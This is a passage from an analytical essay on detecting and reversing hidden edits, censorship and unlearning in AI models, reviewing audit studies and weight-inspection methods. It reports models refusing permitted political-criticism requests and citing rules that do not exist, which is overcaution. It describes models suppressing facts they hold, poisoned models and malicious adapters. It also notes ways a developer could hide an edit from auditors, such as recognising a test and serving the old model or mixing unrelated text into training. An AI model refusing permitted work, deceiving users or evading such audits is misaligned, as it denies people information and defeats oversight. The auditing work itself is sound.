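People discovered the May change to Grok by luck. The instruction was so clumsily written that Grok brought up South Africa in answers about baseball. If Grok had made the same claims only when asked about South African farms, users might have mistaken them for the chatbot's usual errors, and the edit could have lasted for months.

People discovered the blocked names partly because "David Mayer" is a common name and partly because the filter crashed the chat. Once the puzzle became popular, people tried other names and found more. A filter that made ChatGPT reply politely that it had little information about Jonathan Turley would have attracted far less attention. Holmen discovered the murder story only because he asked ChatGPT about himself. It could have given the same story to a neighbour or an employer, and he would have had no way of knowing.

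Skill and openness mattered more in the other cases. In February, Walls looked for Grok's instructions, which xAI had left where users could read them. Perplexity advertised its own edit. Anthropic disclosed the hidden limit on Fable deep in a long document, where specialists read about it. Without that disclosure, a few hundred weakened answers in every million would have been very hard to notice.

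These cases are weak evidence of how common hidden edits are, because they can't include any that stayed hidden. Nearly all the changes that people noticed by accident involved a crash, an irrelevant outburst or an accusation against the person asking, and the invented massacre edit involves none of these.

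## Detecting suppressed facts by questioning the model

Most outsiders have only black-box access to a hosted model: they can question it but can't inspect its weights or internal states. They can compare its answers about one country with its answers about another, or its answers this month with last month's. If the model writes out its reasoning, they can check whether the final answer matches it. Most studies so far have examined behavior that models already had on release, but the same tests could detect a later edit if someone ran them before and after it.

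### Matched requests about different governments

The Oversight Board's refusal rates of 14 and 34 percent come from a swap test. In March 2026 the Board sent ten models from six companies the same seven requests about the authorities of ten places. Five of the places, Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, enforce laws against criticising their authorities. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, have no such laws or hardly ever use them. For each place the Board chose four targets: a named leader, a high office, a governing institution or party, and the government in general. It sent every request five times, because a model's answers vary, and got 13,524 usable responses out of a possible 14,000.

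The gap between 14 and 34 percent comes from two requests for political criticism, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three other requests asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and the models refused 41 percent of them for both groups of countries. The last two involved violence, and the models refused more than 90 percent of them for both groups. So the models refused more often for repressive governments only when the request was for material criticizing them.

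This may have an innocent explanation, since a flyer that is harmless in London can put someone in prison in Bangkok. The opinion answers partly support that explanation. When models advised against protesting in restrictive countries, 57 percent of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12 percent for permissive countries. But the requests came from an address in Australia, where the flyers are legal, and none indicated that the user lived under the government in question.

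The averages also combine very different refusal rates. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash wrote every flyer and limerick, and GPT-5.2 refused at almost the same rate for permissive and restrictive countries (23 and 24 percent). Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16 percent of requests about permissive countries and 59 percent about restrictive ones, and Llama 4 Maverick refused 0 and 30 percent. The Board's table on Taiwan contradicts some of the Board's own text. For example, it lists Gemini 3 Flash as refusing a quarter of the requests about Taiwan. Swapping the labels of the Gemini and DeepSeek models, and of the two GPT models, would make the numbers agree. The labels may therefore have been mixed up, and anyone who wants to rank individual models should check the raw data first.

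Eight of the ten models cited rules against criticising particular leaders, but the rules don't seem to exist, since the same models produced material criticising them at other times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once refused to make a flyer against Turkey's president, citing a rule that "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", but it fulfilled one of the five requests for that flyer.

The results for Taiwan show why the Board could not determine what caused the gap. Taiwan is a free country by the Board's criteria, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5 percent of requests for criticism of Taiwan's authorities, against 47.5 percent for the other permissive countries. Fear of local law can't explain this. The model more likely learned to treat Taiwan as a delicate subject, either from its training data or from later training meant to keep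 it out of political trouble.

The Board tested the models only in English, through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, with their extra safety filters switched off. Its results therefore describe the models themselves, and a chatbot built on one of them may refuse more or less.

### How many prompts a swap test needs

Suppose that a model really does refuse 14 percent of requests about one group of countries and 34 percent about another. A tester who sent ten prompts per group would expect one or two refusals in the first and three or four in the second, which could easily be chance. Researchers often aim for 80 percent power, an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap that really exists, and accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm where there is none. A standard formula then gives the number of prompts for each group:

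n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ is 0.14, p₂ is 0.34, and p̄ is their average, 0.24. The value 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent significance level and 0.84 to 80 percent power. The first term in the square brackets is 1.96 × 0.604 = 1.184, and the second is 0.84 × 0.587, about 0.494. The square of their sum is about 2.82, and dividing it by 0.2² = 0.04 gives 70.4, so the tester needs 71 prompts per group. A wider gap requires fewer prompts. For Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 and 59 percent, the formula gives 19 per group.

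The formula assumes that each prompt supplies independent evidence, but repeated prompts don't. Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, so the last four added little evidence to the first. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of related answers in a cluster and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With five repeats and a ρ of 0.8, the multiplier is 4.2, and the tester needs about 300 answers per group, spread over 60 different prompts. The Board had 40 different prompts per group for each model.

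Prompts about the same country are also related. Two kinds of request and four targets give eight prompts per country. If ρ among these were 0.3, the multiplier would be 3.1, and the tester would need about 220 different prompts per group, or 28 countries, while the Board had five. These values of ρ are illustrative, but they show why thousands of responses can provide much less evidence than they seem to.

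The Board partly dealt with this with a statistical model that allows for differences between AI models, countries and targets. It estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive countries, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.8 to 27. The interval is wide, as would be expected with ten countries. It excludes 1, so the gap is probably real for the places tested, but the Board picked those places deliberately, so they don't represent the whole world.

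### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

A model can refuse to answer because of ignorance, caution or suppression. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes these causes easier to tell apart. If the reasoning contains a fact that the answer leaves out, ignorance does not explain the omission.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, used this idea to audit DeepSeek-R1. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times, an organisation that archives articles deleted from the Chinese internet, and asked the model in Mandarin to comment on each one. As a comparison they used 20 topics that have nothing to do with China, such as the blockage of the Suez Canal in 2021. For every response they calculated a relevance score:

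relevance = (topic words in the answer / topic words in the reasoning) × 100

If the reasoning uses four words from the topic and the answer uses only one of them, the score is 25. A score of zero means the model reasoned about the topic but used none of the topic's words in its answer.

Open refusals were rare. Twelve topics (1.9 percent) produced an error message or an empty reply, and another 72 (about 11 percent) scored zero, so a user who looked only for refusals would have missed six out of seven affected topics. Topics about courts and the police, politics and history were the worst affected. No environment, technology or comparison topics were affected.

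The score is crude, though, because an honest answer that paraphrases the topic can score zero, while an official falsehood that repeats the topic's name scores 100. The comparison is also not quite fair, since none of the 20 ordinary topics is about China. A better set would have included Chinese topics that censors ignore, such as a football result.

In a second test, the researchers gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, a related model, and treated its output as the answer that R1 should have given. R1's actual answers to questions about specific events often lacked words that appeared in V3's, such as "transparency" and "fact". This is weaker evidence, because two models can word the same reasoning differently. The researchers also took R1's more frequent use of "innovation" and "enhance" as a sign of propaganda because both words are common in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's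 newspaper, but they are also common in company reports.

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) instead compared R1 with other models. They separated "global" censorship, where nearly all models refuse, from "local" censorship, where one model refuses or misleads and the others answer, a distinction that resembles the one between concealment and censorship. Separating the two proved necessary when they tried an existing collection of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive in China. OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83 percent of them because many asked for something harmful, so an auditor would have been badly wrong to count those refusals as Chinese censorship.

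They therefore collected questions from Reddit, Twitter and a language model, discarded any that one of three reference models flagged as unsafe, and kept only those that R1 censored. This left 10,030 prompts. For 97 percent of these, R1 skipped its reasoning and gave a stock passage favourable to China, and for the rest it refused outright.

The researchers chose prompts that were censored, so the collection can't show how often R1 censors. To measure the rate, they wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. R1 censored more than 90 percent of the questions on 86 of the subjects, including all 30 questions on 66 of them.

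This is far more than Qiu and colleagues found in the same model. Naseh and colleagues tested R1 itself, although Qiu and colleagues suggest that they used smaller "distilled" models, which learn from a larger model's answers, and that such models are more strictly moderated. When Naseh and colleagues also tried six distilled versions, at most 0.3 percent of the prompts led to censored answers. The difference in measurement explains the gap better, since a recited passage about Taiwan passes a keyword test if it contains the word "Taiwan". It can't be the whole explanation, because R1 wrote out its reasoning in nearly all of one team's tests and skipped it in most of the other's. How each team accessed the model, or the wording "please comment on this social issue", may also have mattered.

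Naseh and colleagues also gave all 10,030 prompts to QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba. When they ran it on their own computers, it clearly refused only 13 times, mostly on questions about the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. In one of those Tiananmen refusals, its reasoning included the protests, the dates of the crackdown and the many deaths before the model concluded that the subject was too sensitive. This count excludes evasive or slanted answers, so it doesn't show that QwQ answered the other prompts frankly.

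The same model was much stricter on Alibaba's own website. The researchers couldn't see why, but the comparison narrows the possible causes. If a downloaded copy answers a question that the company's website blocks, and both really use the same weights, the company must have added something around the model, such as an output filter or a system prompt. Outsiders can make this comparison only when the developer publishes the weights. Comparing a model's reasoning with its answers requires the developer to show the reasoning, and a company that wanted to hide an edit could stop showing it.

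### Evidence that a model knows what it denies

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) looks for suppressed knowledge more directly, in two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. These models often make false statements about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, but they occasionally answer correctly. If a model sometimes names the symbols people use to commemorate the Tiananmen killings, it must contain that information.

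The researchers started with 960 questions on 12 such subjects and kept those that one of the Qwen models answered least accurately. The final test had 90 questions. To list the facts for each question, they collected 20 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, kept the facts that appeared at least three times, and had a Google model verify them. This produced more than 1,500 facts, so they could count how many a Qwen model mentioned and how many it contradicted.

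The smaller Qwen model revealed 26 percent of the facts when asked each question ten times in the ordinary way. After further training on examples of honest conversation, it revealed 73 percent. The training examples were unrelated to the censored subjects, so the model can't have learned the facts from them. This is good evidence of suppression, but the method changes the weights, so someone with only black-box access could not have used it.

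Some methods that don't change the weights also worked. The best of them greatly increased the number of true facts in answers from DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, three much larger Chinese models. With ordinary questions, all three had scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty. No method removed every falsehood. Several of the successful ones seemed to work more by disrupting suppression than by encouraging honesty, and telling a model to be truthful was less effective.

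The team also tested whether a model can recognise its own false answers. They showed a Qwen model one of its answers as if another model had written it, and asked whether the answer was accurate. The model did almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini, which has no such censorship. Asking a model to confess to a false answer was less reliable. The larger Qwen model confessed too often, and the smaller one confessed more often after true answers than after false ones.

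These results somewhat overstate how well the method works. The researchers left out answers that were partly true and partly false, which human judges also find hard to classify. And because the list of facts came from GPT-4.1-mini, a Qwen model's honesty score measures its agreement with an American model. This matters little for well-documented events, but on a disputed question, such as how many people died, the method could mark a defensible estimate as a lie.

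Recovering knowledge from a model is much more informative than failing to recover any. In the invented massacre case, if a model describes "disturbances" when asked directly but gives the survivors' account in detail elsewhere, training has suppressed the account without removing it. If no method recovers the account, the company may have removed it thoroughly, or the model may never have learned about a killing in a provincial city.

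### Traces of unlearning in ordinary answers

Unlearning might be detectable even by someone who doesn't know what the developer removed. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell a model's original outputs from its outputs after unlearning. The forgotten material came from a test of dangerous knowledge. The classifier identified the unlearned model with more than 90 percent accuracy, even from answers to questions unrelated to that material, and unlearning was easier to detect in larger models.

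Detection is harder for outsiders than this suggests. The traces are clearest in the model's internal activations, which users of a hosted model can't see, according to a conference poster by Chen, Pal and colleagues. A summary of *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* on the website Paper Notes includes results for a classifier that used only the model's text. With one common unlearning method and unrelated questions, its accuracy was 96 percent for a model with 34 billion weights but 54 percent for one with 7 billion, barely better than chance. A cruder method left traces in the text of nearly every answer. The classifier also needs examples from before and after unlearning, or at least from similar models, and according to the summary, a classifier trained on one Llama model worked poorly on others.

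In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) point out that even when nobody can retrieve the knowledge a developer removed, someone may still be able to infer what it was about. That would help a journalist looking for deleted facts about a massacre, but it would equally help an attacker looking for deleted information about a pathogen. Developers have many respectable reasons to use unlearning, so its use alone is not suspicious.

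### Whether a hosted model has changed

Someone who has used a model for months may suspect that its answers have changed, but a few odd replies prove nothing, because the answers vary anyway. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this suspicion into a statistical test. The tester collects many answers to the same prompts from two sources, which can be one service at two different times, and measures how much the answers resemble each other:

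difference = (average similarity within the first set) + (average similarity within the second set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

In the version that worked best, the similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same word or word-piece. Suppose two January answers to a prompt agree at 30 of 50 positions on average, as do two February answers, but a January answer and a February answer agree at only 24. The difference is 30 + 30 − (2 × 24), or 12. If the model had not changed, the difference should be close to zero.

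To see whether a difference of 12 is too large to be chance, the tester can pool the January and February answers, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the difference, repeating this many times. If fewer than 5 percent of the splits give a difference that large, the model has probably changed.

With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected a typical alteration 77 percent of the time. The alterations included watermarking the text and storing the weights less precisely to save money. The researchers then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, spending less than a dollar on each. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published.

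In one experiment, they trained a Llama model on computer code and then tested it on passages from Wikipedia. The test still detected the change more than half the time. Ordinary finetuning on one subject shows up in answers about others, so a tester doesn't have to guess which subject the company changed. The tester can also choose the prompts. Someone who suspected an edit to what the model says about the massacre could ask about the city, its hospital and the commanding general.

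A pass is much weaker evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes using the same test on three unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. The test flagged one service's versions of GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini as different from OpenAI's. The paper warns that a pass would not prove that a service provides the model it advertises, because the test covers only the prompts tried.

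Cheaper methods make it possible to monitor a model continuously. Some services report the logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to each possible next word-piece. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a model the single letter "x", asked for one word-piece in reply, and recorded these numbers. They repeated this several times because the numbers fluctuate slightly, then compared the averages from two periods. If the average for one word-piece moved from −0.5 to −0.7 and the average for another moved from −2.0 to −1.6, the average size of the shifts would be 0.3. A shuffling test like the one above shows whether such a shift is larger than the usual fluctuation.

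To test their method, the researchers made 290 slightly altered versions of five small models. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, their method scored 0.915, while an older method, model equality testing, scored 0.670. The researchers' method could detect one step of ordinary finetuning on one example. Using it to test a model every hour for a year would cost 14 cents, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

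They then monitored 189 services from ten providers for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public, which users might reasonably expect to stay the same. They found no changes in OpenAI's 19 services and one among xAI's 14. Because they had no record of the true changes, they reported only very large jumps, and nobody knows how many smaller ones they missed.

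They asked some of the providers to explain earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish new weights from a software update or different hardware, and one of the 37 changes was probably a superficial adjustment to how the service splits text into pieces.

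Providers can also make this kind of monitoring harder. Only 23 percent of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, reported the necessary numbers. In September 2025, OpenAI began refusing OpenRouter requests for fewer than 16 word-pieces from its GPT-4.1 models, which made the one-piece test impossible there. A dishonest provider could also try to recognise the test and use the old model to answer it.

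*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that does not need these probabilities. It first searches for prompts to which a model is about equally likely to give either of two answers, because a tiny change in the weights can then shift how often it gives each one. It then checks those frequencies regularly. The method detects changes about as well as methods that use the probabilities, and it costs a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only text.

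None of these monitors works for every kind of edit. An output filter that blocks only questions about the massacre would leave the reply to "x" unchanged, and so would an altered entry in a collection of documents that the model consults only when someone asks about the city. The experiments also did not test models altered by locate-and-edit methods such as ROME, which aim to leave unrelated answers unchanged. Chauvin and colleagues found that even LoRA, a popular form of finetuning that makes much smaller changes to a model, was hard to detect with any of the methods.

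A tester also has to monitor the right product. The instructions altered in 2025 affected the version of Grok on X, so a tester monitoring the separate service that xAI sells to programmers could have found nothing unusual on 14 May.

### Edits and inherited slant

A model can also give censored answers when nobody has told its developer to censor it. If a government removes mentions of a massacre from newspapers and websites, a model trained on those pages will contain little information about it, whoever builds the model. China's rules on online content affect models in this way and also by placing obligations directly on developers.

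Comparing a model's answers across languages is one way to look for the difference. If slant came only from censored Chinese pages, it should be strong in Chinese and weak in English. When Naseh and colleagues translated their 10,030 prompts, R1 censored 99.6 percent of them in Chinese, 81 percent in Korean and 61 percent in Farsi. The English rate was 100 percent by construction, so it can't be compared with the others. But R1 also censored nearly all of the 2,880 fresh English questions, often with a stock passage and no reasoning. That looks more like the result of training aimed at these subjects than of a gap in the text R1 was trained on. The researchers suggest that the pattern across languages may reflect how much attention each language received in that training.

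In the Oversight Board's study, Gemini 3 Pro refused three of five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping and granted the other two. A written rule would probably have produced more consistent results. The Board thinks that some of the differences it found come from weak associations in the training data, and that the more consistent ones probably come from later training. This is reasonable, but a consistent difference isn't proof that anyone intended it.

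Another experiment by Naseh and colleagues shows how a developer could accidentally train a model to censor consistently. They took 1,000 examples for teaching a small model to reason and added 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. The resulting model censored 191 out of 200 new questions about Taiwan and also began to censor other Chinese subjects. Its scores in mathematics and science hardly fell, so ordinary quality checks would not have caught the problem. Developers often train models on the answers of other models, and one who overlooked 30 bad examples could end up with a model whose censorship looks deliberate. Training on R1's answers doesn't always pass on its censorship, since the distilled versions of R1 are nearly uncensored.

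Timing is the better guide, because inherited slant is present from the day a model comes out, while a post-deployment edit begins on a particular date. Someone who had saved a model's answers about the massacre every week could show that "several hundred killed" became "disturbances" from one week to the next, and could repeat the questions often enough to rule out chance. If the model's name and version had stayed the same, the original training data could not explain the change.

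Even then, the outsider would not know who made the change or why. The same evidence would fit an official's threat, an employee acting alone, a clumsy safety update or a new collection of documents.

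## Detecting and reversing edits from the model's weights

Someone with white-box access, such as an auditor or anyone who downloads an open model, can question the model and also record its activations, do arithmetic on its weights and alter them to see what happens.

An inspector who has both the old and new weights can check whether they differ by subtracting one from the other. Working out which fact changed is much harder, especially without the old weights. People who download a tampered model from a sharing platform may not have them.

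### Flagging edited facts

*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) introduced the task of detecting edited facts. The researchers edited two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J (6 billion weights), using ROME, MEMIT, MEND and MALMEN. Like MEND, MALMEN trains a helper network. They then asked about each fact in new words and recorded the activations in the model's last layer and the 1,000 highest probabilities it gave for the next word-piece. They trained a simple classifier on these numbers, using 63 edited and 63 unedited facts.

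The probabilities are useful because editing tends to make a model assign unusually high probability to the edited answer. The researchers scored the classifier with F1, which combines the share of edited facts it caught with the share of the facts it flagged that had been edited. Its scores were 91 to 98 percent for ROME, 74 to 89 percent for MEMIT, 62 to 76 percent for MALMEN and 54 to 81 percent for MEND. MEND also raises the model's confidence in unedited facts, which makes them harder to tell apart from edited ones.

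A classifier can get a fair F1 score while wrongly flagging many unedited facts. When the classifier used only the probabilities, it caught 96 percent of MEND's edits to GPT-J on one dataset and had an F1 score of 77 percent, but only about 64 percent of the facts it flagged had been edited. The test had equal numbers of edited and unedited facts, so the classifier must have flagged about 55 percent of the unedited ones.

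An inspector can train such a classifier without examples of real tampering. The researchers trained it on their own edits to the original GPT-2 XL, then tested it on a further-trained version with different edits. It scored 95 percent on ROME edits, almost as high as before. However, the researchers knew which editing method to look for and had discarded all failed edits. When the training and test facts also came from different datasets, the score for MALMEN fell as low as 7 percent.

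An edit in the prompt doesn't change the weights, but it can change the output probabilities. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make LLMs Forget*, detected such edits from only the ten highest probabilities, with F1 scores of 83 to 86 percent on three models. The comparison favored the classifier, because the edited questions followed a prompt with the new fact and worked examples, while the unedited questions had no such prompt. The classifier may partly have detected the presence of a prompt, which nearly every commercial chatbot has.

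### Why most alarms would be false

About half the facts in these experiments were edited. Edited facts would be rare in a real model, so at the same error rates, a larger share of alarms would be false.

Suppose an inspector checks 10,000 facts, of which someone has edited 10. The detector catches 95 percent of edited facts and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. The share of alarms that are right is:

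(0.95 × 10) / (0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 9,990) = 9.5 / 509 ≈ 1.9 percent

The inspector gets about 510 alarms, and about 500 of them concern unedited facts. In the best result from *Has this Fact been Edited?*, the classifier caught 97.4 percent of ROME's edits and 98.6 percent of its alarms were right, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 1.4 percent. Among 10,000 facts, that classifier would raise about 148 alarms, of which only about 10 would be right. For half the alarms to be right, a detector that catches 95 percent of edits would need a false-alarm rate of about one in a thousand.

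Running a second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two detectors that rely on unusual confidence will probably both wrongly flag well-known facts, such as the capital of France, as edits.

Narrowing the search helps more. If the inspector checks only 100 facts about the massacre and the officers involved, and 10 of these are edited, the same detector raises 14 alarms on average, about two thirds of them correct. But the inspector finds edits only on subjects that already seemed suspicious.

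### Sorting edits into harmless and malicious

A flagged fact could be a correction or a lie. In *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*, Li, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to train classifiers to tell which. They collected 1,432 examples and used three methods to edit most of them into four models. These edits were factual updates, misinformation, offensive remarks, bias or harmful advice, and the remaining examples were left unedited. Eight classifiers sorted the examples into these six groups using the model's activations or its output, with an average F1 of about 75 percent.

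The classifiers seem mostly to have detected an edit's topic and wording rather than its purpose, which limits their usefulness. The factual updates came from a dataset of encyclopaedic questions, such as what position Cadwalader Evans held. Many of the harmful examples came from a collection of harmful statements, which OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted into types. One example of "misinformation" is that it's okay to cheat on your taxes because the government steals from us anyway. A reader could tell this apart from the sentence about Evans without knowing whether anyone had edited a model.

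The results support this explanation. For one editing method on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, a classifier given only the text of the question and answer, without probabilities or activations, scored higher than all seven others. On Llama 2 13B, another editing method succeeded only 2 percent of the time, yet the best classifier scored 82 percent. Li and colleagues suggest that failed edits leave traces that reveal what the editor intended. A simpler explanation is that the classifier inferred the type of edit from the question. When Li and colleagues ran classifiers on unedited models, most of the classifiers labelled most of the facts as edits.

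Two people with master's degrees also checked the classifiers' output and mostly agreed with it. But they saw only samples that the classifiers had got right, so their agreement is weak evidence that the classifiers are accurate.

A classifier like this would probably miss the massacre edit. The sentence "disturbances took place in the city, with an unknown number of casualties" contains no offensive or biased wording and resembles an ordinary encyclopaedic update. The survivors' account, in which soldiers shot at a crowd, might look more alarming.

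The main difficulty, even with better training examples, is that someone has to decide which ones are misinformation before training starts, and the classifier can only reproduce that person's judgment. If the government supplied the labels, the survivors' account would count as misinformation. The same edit can also be labelled a correction in one dataset and an attack in another. Mao and colleagues' benchmark of malicious edits, for example, lists 1,868 questions about "real-world updates" under misinformation, on the grounds that outdated knowledge misleads people.

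### Reading an edit out of the weights

The detectors described so far need a list of facts to check. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* does not need one because it starts from the edited matrix.

Because the rows of a ROME change are multiples of one another, each points in one of two opposite directions. In the GPT models, more than 80 percent of these rows point the same way, so adding the change makes the rows of the edited matrix much more alike. For one type of fact in GPT-2 XL, their average similarity rose more than 175-fold, which makes the edited layer easy to find. In Llama 3 8B, about half the rows of the change point each way, so the effects cancel out and row similarity no longer reveals the edited layer.

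The researchers' main method, EditScope, recovers the new answer that an edit planted. They made 600 practice edits and put each edited matrix into the model in turn, always with the same five meaningless tokens as input. They trained one layer, without altering the edited matrix, until the model produced the planted answer. They could then insert a matrix with an unknown edit and read off the answer.

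On new ROME edits, EditScope recovered the planted answer 96 percent of the time for Llama 3 8B and 91 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy fell by only a few points for types of fact that the training had not covered. On AlphaEdit edits, it recovered the answer 3 percent of the time or less. The researchers think this is because AlphaEdit makes the new answer less prominent in the weights than ROME does.

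An inspector who recovers a planted answer such as "Belgium" still doesn't know whether the edit concerns a singer's citizenship or a factory's location. The researchers trained another classifier to identify the relation, meaning the kind of fact involved. For Llama 3, it was right 92 percent of the time when choosing between two relations but only 27 percent of the time when choosing among 30. They did not try to recover the subject.

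*Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) describes a way to recover the subject of an edit from the difference between the old and new weights. The method works because the model's internal representation of a name stays much the same whatever sentence the name appears in. An inspector can therefore put candidate names into a generic sentence and see which one fits the change in the weights. The inspector then picks the most likely question from a list of candidates and asks the old model, which gives the original answer.

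The paper reasonably calls this procedure an attack. If a company edited a private man's old debt out of a downloadable model, anyone with both versions might be able to recover his name and the debt. A journalist could use the same procedure to find out which general's name had been removed.

The strongest current AI models can find some tampering just by reading a model's weights. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports tests in which AI models received the weights of small language models as plain text and could not run code. In all 10 runs, OpenAI's Astra flagged a model that had been poisoned during its original training. When the poisoning came through later finetuning, which is closer to a post-deployment edit, Astra flagged it in 7 runs.

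A harder test used pairs of adapters, small sets of additional weights that change a model's behaviour. One adapter in each pair made the model lie or run a scam. Astra picked the malicious one in 23 of 32 cases, and guessing would do at least as well about one time in a hundred. Qwen3.8-27B got 14 right, no better than guessing. No model could describe the malicious behaviour, so an inspector might have suspected an adapter without knowing what it did.

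### Comparing activations before and after finetuning

Synthetic document finetuning spreads its changes across the network, so there is no single edited matrix to examine. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the activations of the original and finetuned models instead.

The researchers ran both models on 10,000 random texts and recorded the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens. They subtracted the original model's activations from the finetuned model's and averaged the results. The texts had nothing to do with the finetuning, yet the average difference contained information about its subject. They used two methods to read it:

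- They inserted the difference into a short prompt and looked at which words the model then found most likely.
- They added a multiple of it to the finetuned model's activations while the model wrote, which exaggerated whatever the finetuning had taught.

The researchers tested this on 33 finetuned models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. Twenty of these had learned false facts from invented documents. One of the twenty was a small Google model trained on false claims about baking cakes. Its difference pointed to the word "Culinary". When the researchers exaggerated the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model started to write about cake baking.

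An AI agent based on GPT-5 then used these results to try to work out what each model had learned. It identified the general subject more than twice as well as agents that could only question the models, and specific details more than 30 times as well. For the cake model, it concluded that someone had trained the model on technical cooking instructions, which earned 3 points out of 5. An inspector would know from this to check what the model says about baking, but would still have to compare its answers with a cookbook to find the error.

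An editor can hide most of this trace by mixing unrelated text into the training data, although the model sometimes learns the implanted claim less well as a result. Slocum and colleagues' recipe for deep edits already included one ordinary web page for every invented document. Routine updates may hide an edit in much the same way. If a company trained its model on thousands of subjects at once and included a few hundred documents about "disturbances", the average difference would probably reflect the update as a whole. The researchers themselves warn that models finetuned on a single subject may be poor stand-ins for models with broader finetuning.

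Probes test a particular claim instead of searching for a subject. For their stricter probe, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They included the true implants so that the probe couldn't succeed merely by detecting that a claim came from invented documents. They trained the probe on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each subject. The probe caught most of the false claims but missed the most plausible ones about recent events.

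The researchers found that the probe was responding partly to how normal a statement seemed. The invented documents contained more words that express surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the researchers suspect that the probe relied on this. An editor who noticed the pattern could remove it by having the documents rewritten in a duller style. The probe also depends on someone having labeled which of its training claims were false.

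### Removing an edit

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* also presents a way to undo an edit without knowing what it was. The method uses singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each with its own strength. Each piece has the same form as a ROME edit. An edit has to override what the model learned before, so it often ends up in the strongest pieces, which the researchers remove.

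Suppose the original matrix has rows (2, 0) and (0, 0.5), so its pieces have strengths 2 and 0.5. An edit adds 9 to the bottom-right number, which becomes 9.5. If the inspector removes the strongest piece, now the 9.5, the rows become (2, 0) and (0, 0). This removes the edit and keeps the 2, but it also removes the original 0.5. If the edit had added only 1, the bottom-right number would be 1.5, and the strongest piece would be the 2. Removing it would destroy original knowledge and leave the edit in place.

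In GPT-2 XL, removing the strongest piece restored the original answer for 87 percent of ROME edits, and removing 11 pieces restored it for 94 percent. In Llama 3 8B, removing one piece restored 5 percent, but removing 15 restored 80 percent. AlphaEdit's changes are much less prominent, so the researchers had to remove 475 pieces from each edited matrix in GPT-2 XL and 2,162 in Llama 3. The table gives the best results for single edits, with ranges across the models tested.

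| Editing method | Planted answer recovered | Original answer restored |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 91–99% | 63–94% |
| MEND | over 99% | 71–74% |
| MEMIT | 66–91% | 55–75% |
| AlphaEdit | 2–3% | 64–81% |

The 94 percent figure therefore applies to one small model from 2019. The scores are also based on only the first token of the answer, and none of the tests covered synthetic document finetuning. But the method worked about as well when the researchers made 1,000 edits with AlphaEdit, and removing ROME edits from Llama 3 didn't lower its scores on six general tests.

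Removing a planted answer is easier than restoring the original one. In one example, GPT-2 XL's original output placed a National Highway 45 in Georgia. An edit changed the location to Venezuela, and the reversal changed it to Mexico.

The same technique can suggest whether a matrix contains an edit. The researchers removed between 0 and 15 pieces of the matrix and had the model continue 100 random passages each time. An unedited GPT-J gave an average of 1.4 different continuations per passage, and an edited one gave 2.5. The gap was smaller for Llama 3, which averaged 1.4 unedited and 1.8 edited.

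Original answers can return because the edits seem to leave much of the old knowledge in place. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) trained a single mask that switches off selected weights in the edited matrices. It reversed 80 percent of the ROME and MEMIT edits they had trained it on and more than 70 percent of others. When they applied the mask during editing, the success rate of new edits fell from 98 to 38 percent. They conclude that these methods suppress old knowledge instead of overwriting it. If a censor had used one of these methods to change a model's account of the massacre, the original account could well be recoverable.

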